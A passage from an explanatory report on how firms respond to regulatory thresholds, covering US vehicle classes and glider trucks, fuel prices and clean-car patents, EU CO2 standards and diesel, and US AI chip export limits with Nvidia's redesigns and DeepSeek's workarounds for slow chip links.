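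A better test would look at the boundary, as Ito and Sallee did in Japan. If makers redesigned vehicles to qualify as trucks, many models should have just enough ground clearance and few should fall just short. If regulators then changed the minimum, the cluster should move with it. NHTSA has admitted that its classes gave makers a reason to alter designs. That admission suggests the test would find some evidence of redesign, but we can't infer from it how many of the SUVs sold in 2018 would otherwise have been cars.

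Regulators can change the share of new vehicles counted as trucks by changing the definition of a truck. NHTSA's expected 2031 averages for cars and light trucks combine to 34.9 miles per gallon only if about 29% of new vehicles count as light trucks, down from 52% in 2018. Americans are unlikely to give up SUVs that quickly, so the drop probably reflects a narrower definition. It would look like a large switch back to cars even if buyers had kept choosing the same vehicles.

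### New trucks with old engines

A class boundary does the most damage when products outside it escape the rule entirely. Ito and Sallee cite research that found that American livestock farms shrank to stay below the size at which stricter federal rules begin. But another study they cite found no evidence that polluting firms kept themselves small to use an exemption for small plants, although it found that they moved to counties with weaker air-quality rules.

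Glider trucks are a clearer case. A glider kit is a new lorry without its engine, gearbox or rear axle, and an assembler adds used ones to make a working truck. Lattanzio and Lowry (2018) explain in *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations*, a report for the US Congress, that the kits were arguably first meant for reusing a fairly new engine after a crash had wrecked the rest of the truck. The engine only had to meet the standards for the year it was first built.

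That exemption became much more valuable when the EPA tightened its standards for new engines between 2007 and 2010. Compared with the limits for engines built from 1998 to 2003, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, fell to a twentieth, and the limit on soot fell to a tenth.

Assemblers built a few hundred gliders a year between 2004 and 2006, and several thousand a year a decade later. When the EPA modelled pollution from gliders, it assumed that 10,000 were sold in 2015. That figure matches outside comments to the agency, but it is not a count of sales.

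The EPA concluded that assemblers were trying to avoid the new standards. The timing and the age of the engines support this. Most gliders reportedly had engines from 1998 to 2001, before the standards required equipment to clean the exhaust. Assemblers who only wanted to reuse good engines from crashed trucks would also have used many newer engines.

Industry representatives offered another explanation, that a glider cost about 25% less than a new truck, used less fuel and spent less time in the workshop. These advantages matter to a small haulage firm, but some of them come from the exemption. Exhaust-cleaning equipment uses energy, for instance, so an engine without it saves fuel. Gliders could also avoid a stability-control requirement and, if their engines were from before 2000, the requirement for electronic devices that log drivers' hours. But the first requirement dates from 2015,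 and regulators published the guidance confirming the second exemption in 2017, so neither explains much of the growth up to 2015. Nobody has estimated how many gliders assemblers would have sold without the tighter engine standards, but the evidence for switching is much stronger than it is for SUVs.

In EPA laboratory tests simulating steady motorway driving, gliders emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxides and 55 times as much soot as trucks from 2014 and 2015. When the tests simulated frequent speeding up and slowing down, gliders emitted four or five times as much nitrogen oxides and between 50 and 450 times as much soot. The EPA tested only a few trucks, so these ratios may not hold for every glider. The agency used a model to predict that, without limits, gliders would make up 5% of the heavy tractors on American roads in 2025 and emit about a third of the nitrogen oxides and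 soot from all heavy tractors. It valued the health benefits of removing that pollution at $6 billion to $14 billion a year.

In the laboratory, gliders emitted 10 to 20% less greenhouse gas than the new trucks, although the test ignored differences in air resistance. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, estimated the advantage at 4 to 9% and expected better engines to remove it soon. A haulier who bought a glider might therefore have cut carbon emissions slightly while releasing many times more smog-forming gas.

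In 2016 the EPA decided that an old engine in a new truck would generally have to meet the standards for new engines. It kept an exemption for engines that were less than three years old, had run under 100,000 miles or were still within their official useful life, which preserved the original purpose of gliders. From 2018, small assemblers could also use older engines in as many gliders a year as they had built in their best year between 2010 and 2014, up to 300. Basing the cap on past production makes it harder to evade by setting up new companies, because they built no gliders in those years.

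The assemblers asked the EPA to reconsider, and in November 2017, under a new administration, the agency proposed to repeal the limits. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA set standards for new motor vehicles, and the agency now argued that Congress had used "new" to mean vehicles made entirely of new parts. Volvo, Daimler and Navistar supported keeping the limits, even though Daimler sold glider kits itself. They had invested in cleaner engines and were losing sales to trucks that could be sold without them.

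The assemblers also relied on a Tennessee Tech University study that had found rebuilt engines performed about as well as certified new ones. Critics questioned the study's accuracy and the university's links to glider manufacturers. The university then asked the EPA not to use the study until it had finished an internal investigation.

In May 2018 the White House budget office sent the repeal back because the EPA hadn't analysed how much pollution it would cause. On 6 July the EPA announced that it would not enforce the cap for the time being. Environmental groups sued, a federal appeals court suspended that decision on 18 July, and the agency withdrew it on 26 July. In September 2018 the cap was still in force while the EPA worked on a revision. California was preparing its own rule, which would allow gliders only with engines from 2010 or later.

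## Does favouring a technology redirect research, and can that be worth the cost?

The glider exemption changed which engines went into new trucks, but all of those engines already existed. A rule could matter far more if it changed what firms try to invent, because a good invention can stay in use after the rule ends.

Research is harder to observe than sales. Carmakers rarely publish how they divide their research budgets between technologies, so economists usually measure research by counting patents, which patent offices sort by subject.

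### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used patents to test whether expensive fuel pushes research towards cars that use less fuel or none. They called a patent "clean" if it concerned electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles, and "dirty" if it concerned the internal combustion engine. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which gave them 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

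Fuel prices and clean patents could rise together for many reasons, so the study compared firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Prices differed between firms because countries changed their fuel taxes at different times and each firm depended on some countries more than others. The study calculated each firm's fuel price as an average of national prices, weighted by where the firm had patented up to 1985. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would count twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

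A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents the following year and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Dirty patents for making engines burn less fuel showed no clear change, while other engine patents fell by about 8%. Expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable but also draws buyers away from engines, and the two effects may have roughly offset each other in the fuel-saving patents.

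Growing concern about the climate could have raised both fuel taxes and clean research. Aghion and colleagues checked this by adding electricity prices to their analysis. Climate concern would probably have raised electricity prices too, yet higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents.

How much clean patenting rises with fuel prices is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers used fuel taxes instead of prices, a 10% increase in taxes was associated with only 4% more clean patents. When they started the analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, two of their three statistical methods found no increase in clean patents. They prefer the third method, partly because it fits the data best.

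### How past research steers later research

A firm's own past research also mattered. A firm that had done 10% more clean research produced about 3% more clean patents. A firm that had done 10% more dirty research produced between 5% and 6% more dirty patents but only about 1.4% more clean ones. A firm also produced 2.7% more clean patents if other firms had done 10% more clean research in the countries where its inventors worked.

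Since most past research had been on engines, these habits favoured more research on engines. Aghion and colleagues found in simulations that if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices would bring that date forward to 2020. When the researchers removed the influence of past research from the model, the same price increase achieved much less, because each year's clean inventions no longer led to more the next year.

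They conclude that governments should act strongly at first and could relax the policy once enough knowledge of clean technology has built up. The dates are only a rough guide, because they measure knowledge by adding up patents and assume that firms will keep responding as they did before 2005.

A fuel price doesn't single out a technology, so these results don't directly show the effect of favouring one. The study also examined two other policies, including government research subsidies. The subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, but a 10% increase was associated with about 0.8% more patents on efficient engines. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so research may have shifted towards what the subsidies funded.

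The other policy was regulation, which the study scored from 0 to 5 by how strictly countries limited exhaust pollutants. It found no effect on either kind of patent, but the estimate is very imprecise, as one step up the scale could have done anything from cutting clean patents by a quarter to raising them by a third. Carmakers can also meet limits on exhaust pollutants by cleaning the exhaust, without researching electric cars. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of mandates like California's. A better test would compare the patents of carmakers covered by a mandate with those of similar carmakers that weren't covered.

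### What European carmakers did after 2007

A standard can also speed up the use of technology that already exists. In 2007 the European Commission announced a limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for each maker's average new car, fully binding from 2015. *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021), a study of how makers responded, reports that official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011.

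To find out why emissions fell, Reynaert estimated how they depend on a car's weight, size and power, and measured how much they fell each year for cars with the same features. A shift to smaller or less powerful cars explained none of the fall, although cars might have grown more without the rule. Technology appeared to be improving about twice as fast as before the announcement.

When he replaced the official figures with estimates of the fuel cars used on the road, based on drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings, much of the improvement disappeared.

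| Improvement for cars with the same features | Official test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year, 2008 to 2011 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Increase over the average for earlier years (percentage points) | 2.4 | 0.7 |

About 30% of the extra improvement in cars' efficiency after 2007 was real, and the other 70% came from gaming the test. Makers could prepare a single car for the laboratory with tape, special tyres and software that made the engine run differently during the test. Cars had already been getting more efficient before the announcement, and these percentages cover only the improvement beyond that trend.

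Several governments also put pressure on makers by starting to tax cars according to their CO2 emissions at about the same time as the limit, and most makers reached the target by 2011, four years early. To isolate the standard's effect, Reynaert simulated the car market with and without it. He found that it cut real emissions by 5%, compared with the intended 18%. A limit that didn't loosen with weight would have cut them by 11%, because makers would also have changed their prices to sell more low-emission cars. Germany, whose makers sold heavy cars, had lobbied for the weight adjustment, while France and Italy had opposed it.

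The simulated costs to buyers and makers exceeded the value of the CO2 saved. Total benefits slightly exceeded costs only when Reynaert added others, such as fewer accidents and fuel savings that buyers tend to undervalue. Better enforcement would have raised the cost of cars, but Reynaert finds that it would have made the policy worthwhile by cutting emissions much more.

None of this shows that the standard redirected research. EU officials designed it with technologies in mind that makers could already buy, such as direct fuel injection and systems that stop the engine at traffic lights. The standard did change how quickly makers fitted them and how hard they worked on the test.

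### Why favour a technology at all?

Suppose engine improvements cost €50 for each gram of CO2 per kilometre they save. Electric cars cost €100 per gram at first, but the cost falls steadily to €30 by the time makers have built a million of them. Under a neutral rule, a maker that considers only this year's costs will improve its engines.

If each electric car cuts emissions by 100 grams, the first million cost €1.5 billion more than the same cuts from engines. Each later car costs €2,000 less than the same cut from engines, so another 750,000 cars recover the extra spending. A maker that kept all the benefit could fund this itself, but competitors can study its cars, hire its engineers and buy from its suppliers, so they get many of the savings without the early losses. A favour that covers part of those losses may therefore be worth its cost.

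The patent study gives this argument some support, since firms did more clean research where others had done it, but the same was true of dirty research. The measured effect was larger for clean research, though the difference could be due to chance. Learning from others therefore justifies supporting research in general. To justify favouring electric cars in particular, a government also needs evidence that their costs have further to fall, or that past engine research is holding them back.

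Charging stations provide a second argument. If a station costs €60,000 a year to run and earns €100 a year from each electric car nearby, it needs 600 cars to break even. A town with 50 electric cars won't get a station, and without a station, few people there will buy an electric car. The same town might support 1,000 electric cars and a profitable station if it could get past the first few hundred. The government could help it get there and then withdraw the help. Drivers who charge at home weaken the argument, because they can buy an electric car before any station opens.

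Both arguments support funding what is missing. *Should Green Industrial Policy Be Technology Neutral?* recommends aiming support directly at problems such as shared knowledge and lack of financing. Here, that means funding charging stations or research, which, unlike a credit multiplier, doesn't let the rest of a maker's fleet emit more.

The same article warns that policies that are neutral on paper may favour established, polluting industries. The example above shows why, since a neutral rule rewards whatever is cheapest today, and today's prices reflect decades of investment in engines. Azar and Sandén (2011), in *The elusive quest for technology-neutral policies*, conclude that neutrality in climate policy often "neither can nor should be prioritized as the main guiding principle". Even a neutral standard depends on what regulators choose to measure, as the zero rating for electric cars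 showed. *Technology Neutrality for Sustainable Transport*, from the German think tank Agora Verkehrswende, calls for neutral policies alongside technology-specific ones for road transport.

A government has to choose which technology to favour before it knows how far costs will fall. If the cost of electric cars in the example stopped falling at €60 per gram, the extra spending would never pay off. Sandström and Stenkula (2025), in *Is green industrial policy the right choice for the EU?*, argue that EU politicians and officials can't identify the right technologies in advance, and that firms will lobby for support whether or not they deserve it. They prefer emissions trading and other neutral rules. California's credits support part of their case, since regulators there counted on fuel-cell cars that makers never built in the planned numbers. But lobbying also affects standards that name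 no technology, such as the one in which Germany's government won the weight adjustment.

### The catalytic converter

Governments have sometimes pushed firms to develop new technology without choosing it for them. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on car exhaust that no existing technology could meet, and let carmakers decide how to meet them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) describes this as a technology-forcing standard.

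Carmakers hadn't been eager to cut emissions further on their own. In 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's head of emission control, told fellow engineers that the industry had done what was needed. He put the national cost of developing further controls at $10 billion and questioned whether exhaust posed much danger to health. By 1981 most of the industry had settled on the three-way catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases.

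The converter also changed other parts of the car. It works well only if the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the right proportions, and makers came to rely on sensors and electronics to control the mixture. Engineers then found other uses for the electronics. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, nobody in the 1970s had expected emissions rules to help computerise cars.

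The standard was less neutral in practice than on paper, because some regulators were trying to bring about catalytic converters. Their task was also easier than California's with electric cars. Carmakers could add a converter to an existing design, and drivers could use their cars as before. An electric car needed a new kind of battery, somewhere to charge it and a buyer willing to plan longer journeys around charging.

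### Europe's turn to diesel

Diesel cars are the usual example given against favouring a technology. A diesel car emits about 20% less CO2 per kilometre than a comparable petrol car but more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Most European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and many later taxed cars by their CO2 emissions, which also helped diesel. EU pollution limits were also looser for diesel cars. From 2005, a new diesel car could emit 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, compared with 0.08 for a new petrol car.

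By 2007, diesels made up 56% of new cars in the seven large markets that Reynaert studied. A diesel driven 15,000 km a year would emit about 450 kg less CO2 than a petrol car that emits 150 grams per kilometre. But at the legal limits, it would emit about 2.6 kg more nitrogen oxides. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on where people drive, since the same exhaust harms more people in a crowded city.

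The actual trade-off was worse, because many diesels emitted far more pollution on the road than the limits allowed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted cars with software to cheat nitrogen oxide tests. According to Reynaert, the scandal revealed that most European carmakers were breaking the pollution limits.

Low fuel taxes and loose pollution limits favoured diesel specifically. A CO2 tax is neutral between technologies, but it also helped diesel because it ignored other pollutants. Neutral rules alone would therefore not have been enough. Governments would also have had to charge for nitrogen oxides and check emissions on the road. The 2007 standard doesn't seem to have drawn buyers towards diesel, whose share was still 56% in 2011. The earlier tax treatment and better diesel engines are more likely causes of the boom.

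### What happens when the favour ends?

Research into a technology might continue after a government stops favouring it, because firms have already trained engineers and built up knowledge. The patent study suggests this, but it doesn't follow firms after a government withdraws its support. We can't tell from the catalytic converter either, because the emissions limits stayed in force and became stricter.

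Other favoured technologies faded. *Time to question the entrepreneurial state and the mission economy* (2023), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, describes a bubble in Swedish ethanol cars that grew from 2003 and peaked in 2008. Diesel fell to about 12% of new cars in the EU by 2024, after the Volkswagen scandal, restrictions in cities and growing competition from hybrids and electric cars. California's first battery cars had mostly disappeared by the mid-2000s, but electric cars returned within a few years, partly because firms had improved lithium batteries for laptops and phones.

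A larger test is now under way in the United States. Congress cut the fuel-economy fine to zero in July 2025 and, on 30 September, ended the tax credit that had lowered the price of electric cars for buyers by up to $7,500. The EPA then repealed its greenhouse-gas standards in early 2026. The fine and the standards had given carmakers a reason to sell electric cars at a loss.

Sales figures help to separate these causes. Americans bought a record number of electric cars between July and September 2025, after the fine had ended, and about half as many in the following three months. The loss of the tax credit explains that timing much better than the loss of the fine. But the drop overstates the credit's lasting effect, because many people who would have bought later hurried to buy before the credit ended.

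Investment decisions are harder to explain. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge as it cut back its electric plans, and blamed both the end of the tax credit and weaker emissions rules. In December Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, mostly connected with electric vehicles. It stopped making the fully electric version of its F-150 pickup and shifted to hybrids and electric vehicles with a petrol engine to recharge the battery. But carmakers had an interest in blaming policy for costly mistakes, and some of the trouble began before the policies changed. In August 2024, while the tax credit, the fine and the standards were still in place, Ford cancelled a large electric SUV because it didn't expect to make money on it.

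Ford plans to reuse some of its investment by making batteries for electricity storage at a Kentucky plant it had built for electric cars. Carmakers that sell heavily in Europe and China may also keep up more of their research, if firms respond to conditions across all their markets as they did in the patent study. Patent records can't yet show whether this has happened. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the records still lack most of the research that firms have started since July 2025.

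## What did chip makers and AI developers do when export rules limited chip performance?

Firms' responses to a rule are easier to follow in computer chips than in patents, because chip makers publish each product's specifications. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export an AI chip to China if its performance reaches set limits, and officials' default has usually been to refuse. A maker can generally sell a chip just under the limit without a licence, which makes these limits the closest thing in AI policy to Japan's weight steps.

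Export controls have a different purpose from vehicle emissions rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it wanted to keep advanced computing away from China's weapons, intelligence and surveillance programmes. A carmaker that finds a cheaper way to save fuel is helping its regulator, whereas a Chinese developer that trains a good model on weaker chips is working against the US regulator's aim, even if it breaks no rule. Nvidia, the firm that redesigned its products, also wasn't the one whose abilities the US government wanted to limit.

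### What the limits measure

Processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. Chips with higher scores can train a model faster.

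Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave chips idle until the data arrives.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. It matters a lot when a trained model answers requests, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the AI policy research institute IAPS, more bandwidth also helps developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

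Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Regulators use it to catch makers that replace one large chip with several small ones.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Bureau required a licence only for chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. A maker could therefore avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure below its limit. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. In November Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it introduced the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400.

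Slowing the links between chips was the less damaging way to make the H100 comply. The chip scored about 15,800, so Nvidia would have had to cut its processing performance by 70% to get below the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's choice for the A100 is harder to explain, because it slowed the links by a third when a 4% cut in processing performance would have been enough. Presumably many buyers cared less about link speed, since a customer who uses only a few chips at a time hardly notices it.

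A year later the Bureau stopped counting link speed. It kept the performance threshold from 2022, according to The National Law Review (2023), so a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau said some chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800 and H800 needed licences under the new test.

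The Bureau also required a licence for chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that officials wanted to stop buyers from using a larger number of small chips to match one restricted chip. For example, a maker could divide an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 8,000 into four chips that score 2,000 each, and a buyer could put all four in the same server. Each small chip would score below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 10.

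Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" below these limits, in which exporters had to notify the Bureau before a sale. It covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is outside the zone because it scores 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Similarly, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored slightly over 4,800, and Nvidia launched a Chinese version with 11% fewer processing cores that scored just under 4,800.

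The table gives approximate specifications for the versions that go into large AI servers.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

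For the H800, Nvidia had slowed the links between chips and kept the processing performance. For the H20, it reduced processing performance, kept the links fast and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100. If both chips ran at full speed, a training run would take almost seven times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s. But if a model's parameters take up 40 GB, an H20 can read them 100 times a second and an H100 84 times, so the H20 may produce text slightly faster for a single user. Nvidia made the H20, which was poor for training but good for inference, just as developers were starting to get more of their models' ability from inference.

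Nvidia sells the original chips in other countries, so nobody has to estimate what it would have sold without the limits, as researchers must for Japan's cars. The evidence that Nvidia redesigned its products to fit the limits is therefore very strong, even though it comes from one company and a few chips.

### A licence for the H20, then sales of the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 had met the published limits, but officials now restricted the features Nvidia had kept. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In the summer of 2025 officials changed their minds and agreed to license the H20, and in December President Trump said Nvidia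 could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Officials now review export licence applications case by case if the chip scores under 21,000 and has less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

| Date | What US officials did | Nvidia's main product for China |
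|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence for chips with a score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link test and added performance density | H20, with far less processing performance |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | None it could sell without a licence |
| Summer 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200, unmodified |

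AMD's MI325X scores about 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which puts it within 1% of the new limit. AMD was already selling the chip in the United States, and the Bureau names it as an example of one that qualifies, so the regulators seem to have fitted the limit to the chip. In Japan, by contrast, a product that close to a step would suggest a redesign.

The rule also made it hard for anyone to design a new chip around the limit. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of the maker's shipments of that product to American customers, measured by total processing performance. A chip like the H20, which Nvidia developed for China alone, would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment,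 so an exporter can't simply misstate the specifications.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres at first, and by 2026 the Chinese government was responsible for much of the delay. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from their own government. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

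### What DeepSeek changed because of slow links

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and released it in December 2024. The company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the H800's slower links to "regulatory compliance" and describes how DeepSeek's engineers worked around them.

Tensor parallelism, a common way to train large models, splits the arithmetic of each layer between several chips. The chips must exchange partial results at every layer, so the method needs fast links. DeepSeek avoided it during training and relied more on pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips handles its own layers and passes the results to the next group.

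DeepSeek also used a schedule called DualPipe, which lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Suppose one training step takes 10 milliseconds of calculation and 4 milliseconds of data exchange on H100s. On H800s, whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of 900, the exchange takes 9 milliseconds. Without overlap, the step takes 14 milliseconds on H100s and 19 on H800s, but with complete overlap it takes 10 on either chip. The improvement would be useful on H100s too, but it saves 4 milliseconds there and 9 on H800s, so the export rule made the work more worthwhile.

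As a third response, the engineers say they gave each server of H800s eight fast network cards, so that better connections between servers would make up for the slow links inside each one. This is weaker evidence of a response to the rule, because Nvidia's standard H100 servers also have eight.

Other savings in V3 have little to do with the links between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller specialised networks of which only a few run at a time, so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which H800s process faster than 16-bit ones. Developers have reason to reduce computing costs even without export limits. Google had published large mixture-of-experts models before the limits existed, and the French company Mistral, which did not face them, released one in 2023.

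A mixture of experts makes slow links more of a problem, because the chips must keep sending text to whichever chips hold the right experts. It would have been an odd choice if DeepSeek had designed V3 mainly around the H800's slow links. The company seems more likely to have chosen the design to save computation and then had to find ways to cope with the links.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use unmodified chips in someone else's data centre. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling H100s to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could buy them and rent ByteDance computing time. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes the Bureau's earlier guidance that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

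ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in South-East Asia by late 2025. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that this shift had been growing since the US government restricted the H20 that April. But it must have begun before the restriction. In January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already one of the biggest customers of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

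The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that computing capacity rented overseas would make up 24% of China's total by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Chinese law bars companies from sending sensitive data abroad, so they still have to train some customised models at home.

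Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to a combined processing score of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing them between buildings. A licence is also needed if someone else uses the chips to train a model and then supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

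Under the new limit, Chinese developers could still train a model like V3, but it would take longer. V3's final training took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. On 750 H100s it would take about five months at the same efficiency. The Bureau also exempted computing that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. An operator that wants the exemption has to file with the Bureau, presumably because the same chips can train a language model.

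The US Bureau of Industry and Security now claims that its rules have banned such rentals since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the earlier guidance when they rented may find that the government now considers those rentals unlawful.

### The move to Chinese-made chips

The export limits also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chip makers. Huawei has improved its Ascend chips and sent engineers to DeepSeek's headquarters to adapt the chips and software for training. Alibaba has developed its own chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China.

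It is hard to tell how much of this switching American policy caused, because the Chinese government was also pressing companies to switch. In August 2025 it told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025), and regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using them in new data centres. New state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips. The hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong suggest that many Chinese companies would still choose Nvidia if both governments let them.

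Chinese chips have made more progress in inference than in training, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속* (2025). This is probably because a few chips can answer a request, while training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. A company can therefore switch to Huawei chips for inference and keep renting Nvidia chips for training.

American officials seem to have allowed H200 sales to China partly because they thought the sales could slow the country's push for independence in chips, according to unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A limit strict enough to deny Chinese developers good chips also guarantees customers for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. The harm from that only becomes clear years later, if those competitors catch up.

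### Did the limits make developers more efficient?

People disagree about whether models like V3 show that the limits backfired. Some think they do, because developers who couldn't buy enough good chips learned to use computing power more efficiently. Others think these developers would have become efficient anyway, since computing is expensive everywhere, and that the limits only slowed them down.

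The first reading makes some economic sense. Aghion and colleagues found that carmakers patented more clean technology when fuel was expensive, and a shortage of chips should similarly encourage research into saving computation. DeepSeek provides direct, small-scale evidence of this, because it made its choices about parallelism in response to the exact feature that Nvidia cut.

But developers who could buy any chip also used the techniques behind V3's other big savings. Alibaba's Qwen family also includes mixture-of-experts models, and Alibaba reportedly trained its recent models partly on unrestricted chips abroad. If the chip shortage had been the main reason for these designs, developers with plenty of chips should have been much slower to adopt them.

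Both readings could be right. Suppose the limits leave a developer with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage leads it to get 50% more out of each chip. It is then more efficient, but it still has the equivalent of only 60% of the computing power it would have had. For a government that wants to deny capability, the 60% matters more than the efficiency gain. That gain may also spread, because DeepSeek published its methods and rivals with more chips, including American companies, can use them.

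Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the limits hold them back. They rented chips abroad when they could have bought H20s or Huawei chips at home. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that when the Bureau restricted renting in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Executives sometimes exaggerate obstacles to excuse future delays, but they have little reason to invent one that makes their company look weaker.

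Comparing the same company's work on restricted and unrestricted chips would help show whether chip limits led Chinese developers to use more efficient methods. If Alibaba uses the same efficient methods on H100s in Malaysia as on H20s in China, the limits probably aren't the reason for those methods. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make this comparison. The strength of Chinese models is weaker evidence, because we don't know how good they would have been with unlimited chips.

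The new limit on renting may offer another comparison. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need a licence to continue after about 17 February 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance have relied heavily on such centres, while DeepSeek reportedly trained inside China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defended bringing in the first limits quickly because the Bureau had foreseen stockpiling. If the limits mainly slow developers down, the companies that lose rented chips should fall behind DeepSeek, but the gap should soon narrow again if a shortage makes developers much more efficient. Smuggling would make the comparison less reliable, since a former OpenAI researcher claims in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers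 used banned Nvidia chips for their latest models.

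## Which AI laws turn on training compute, and what do they leave uncounted?

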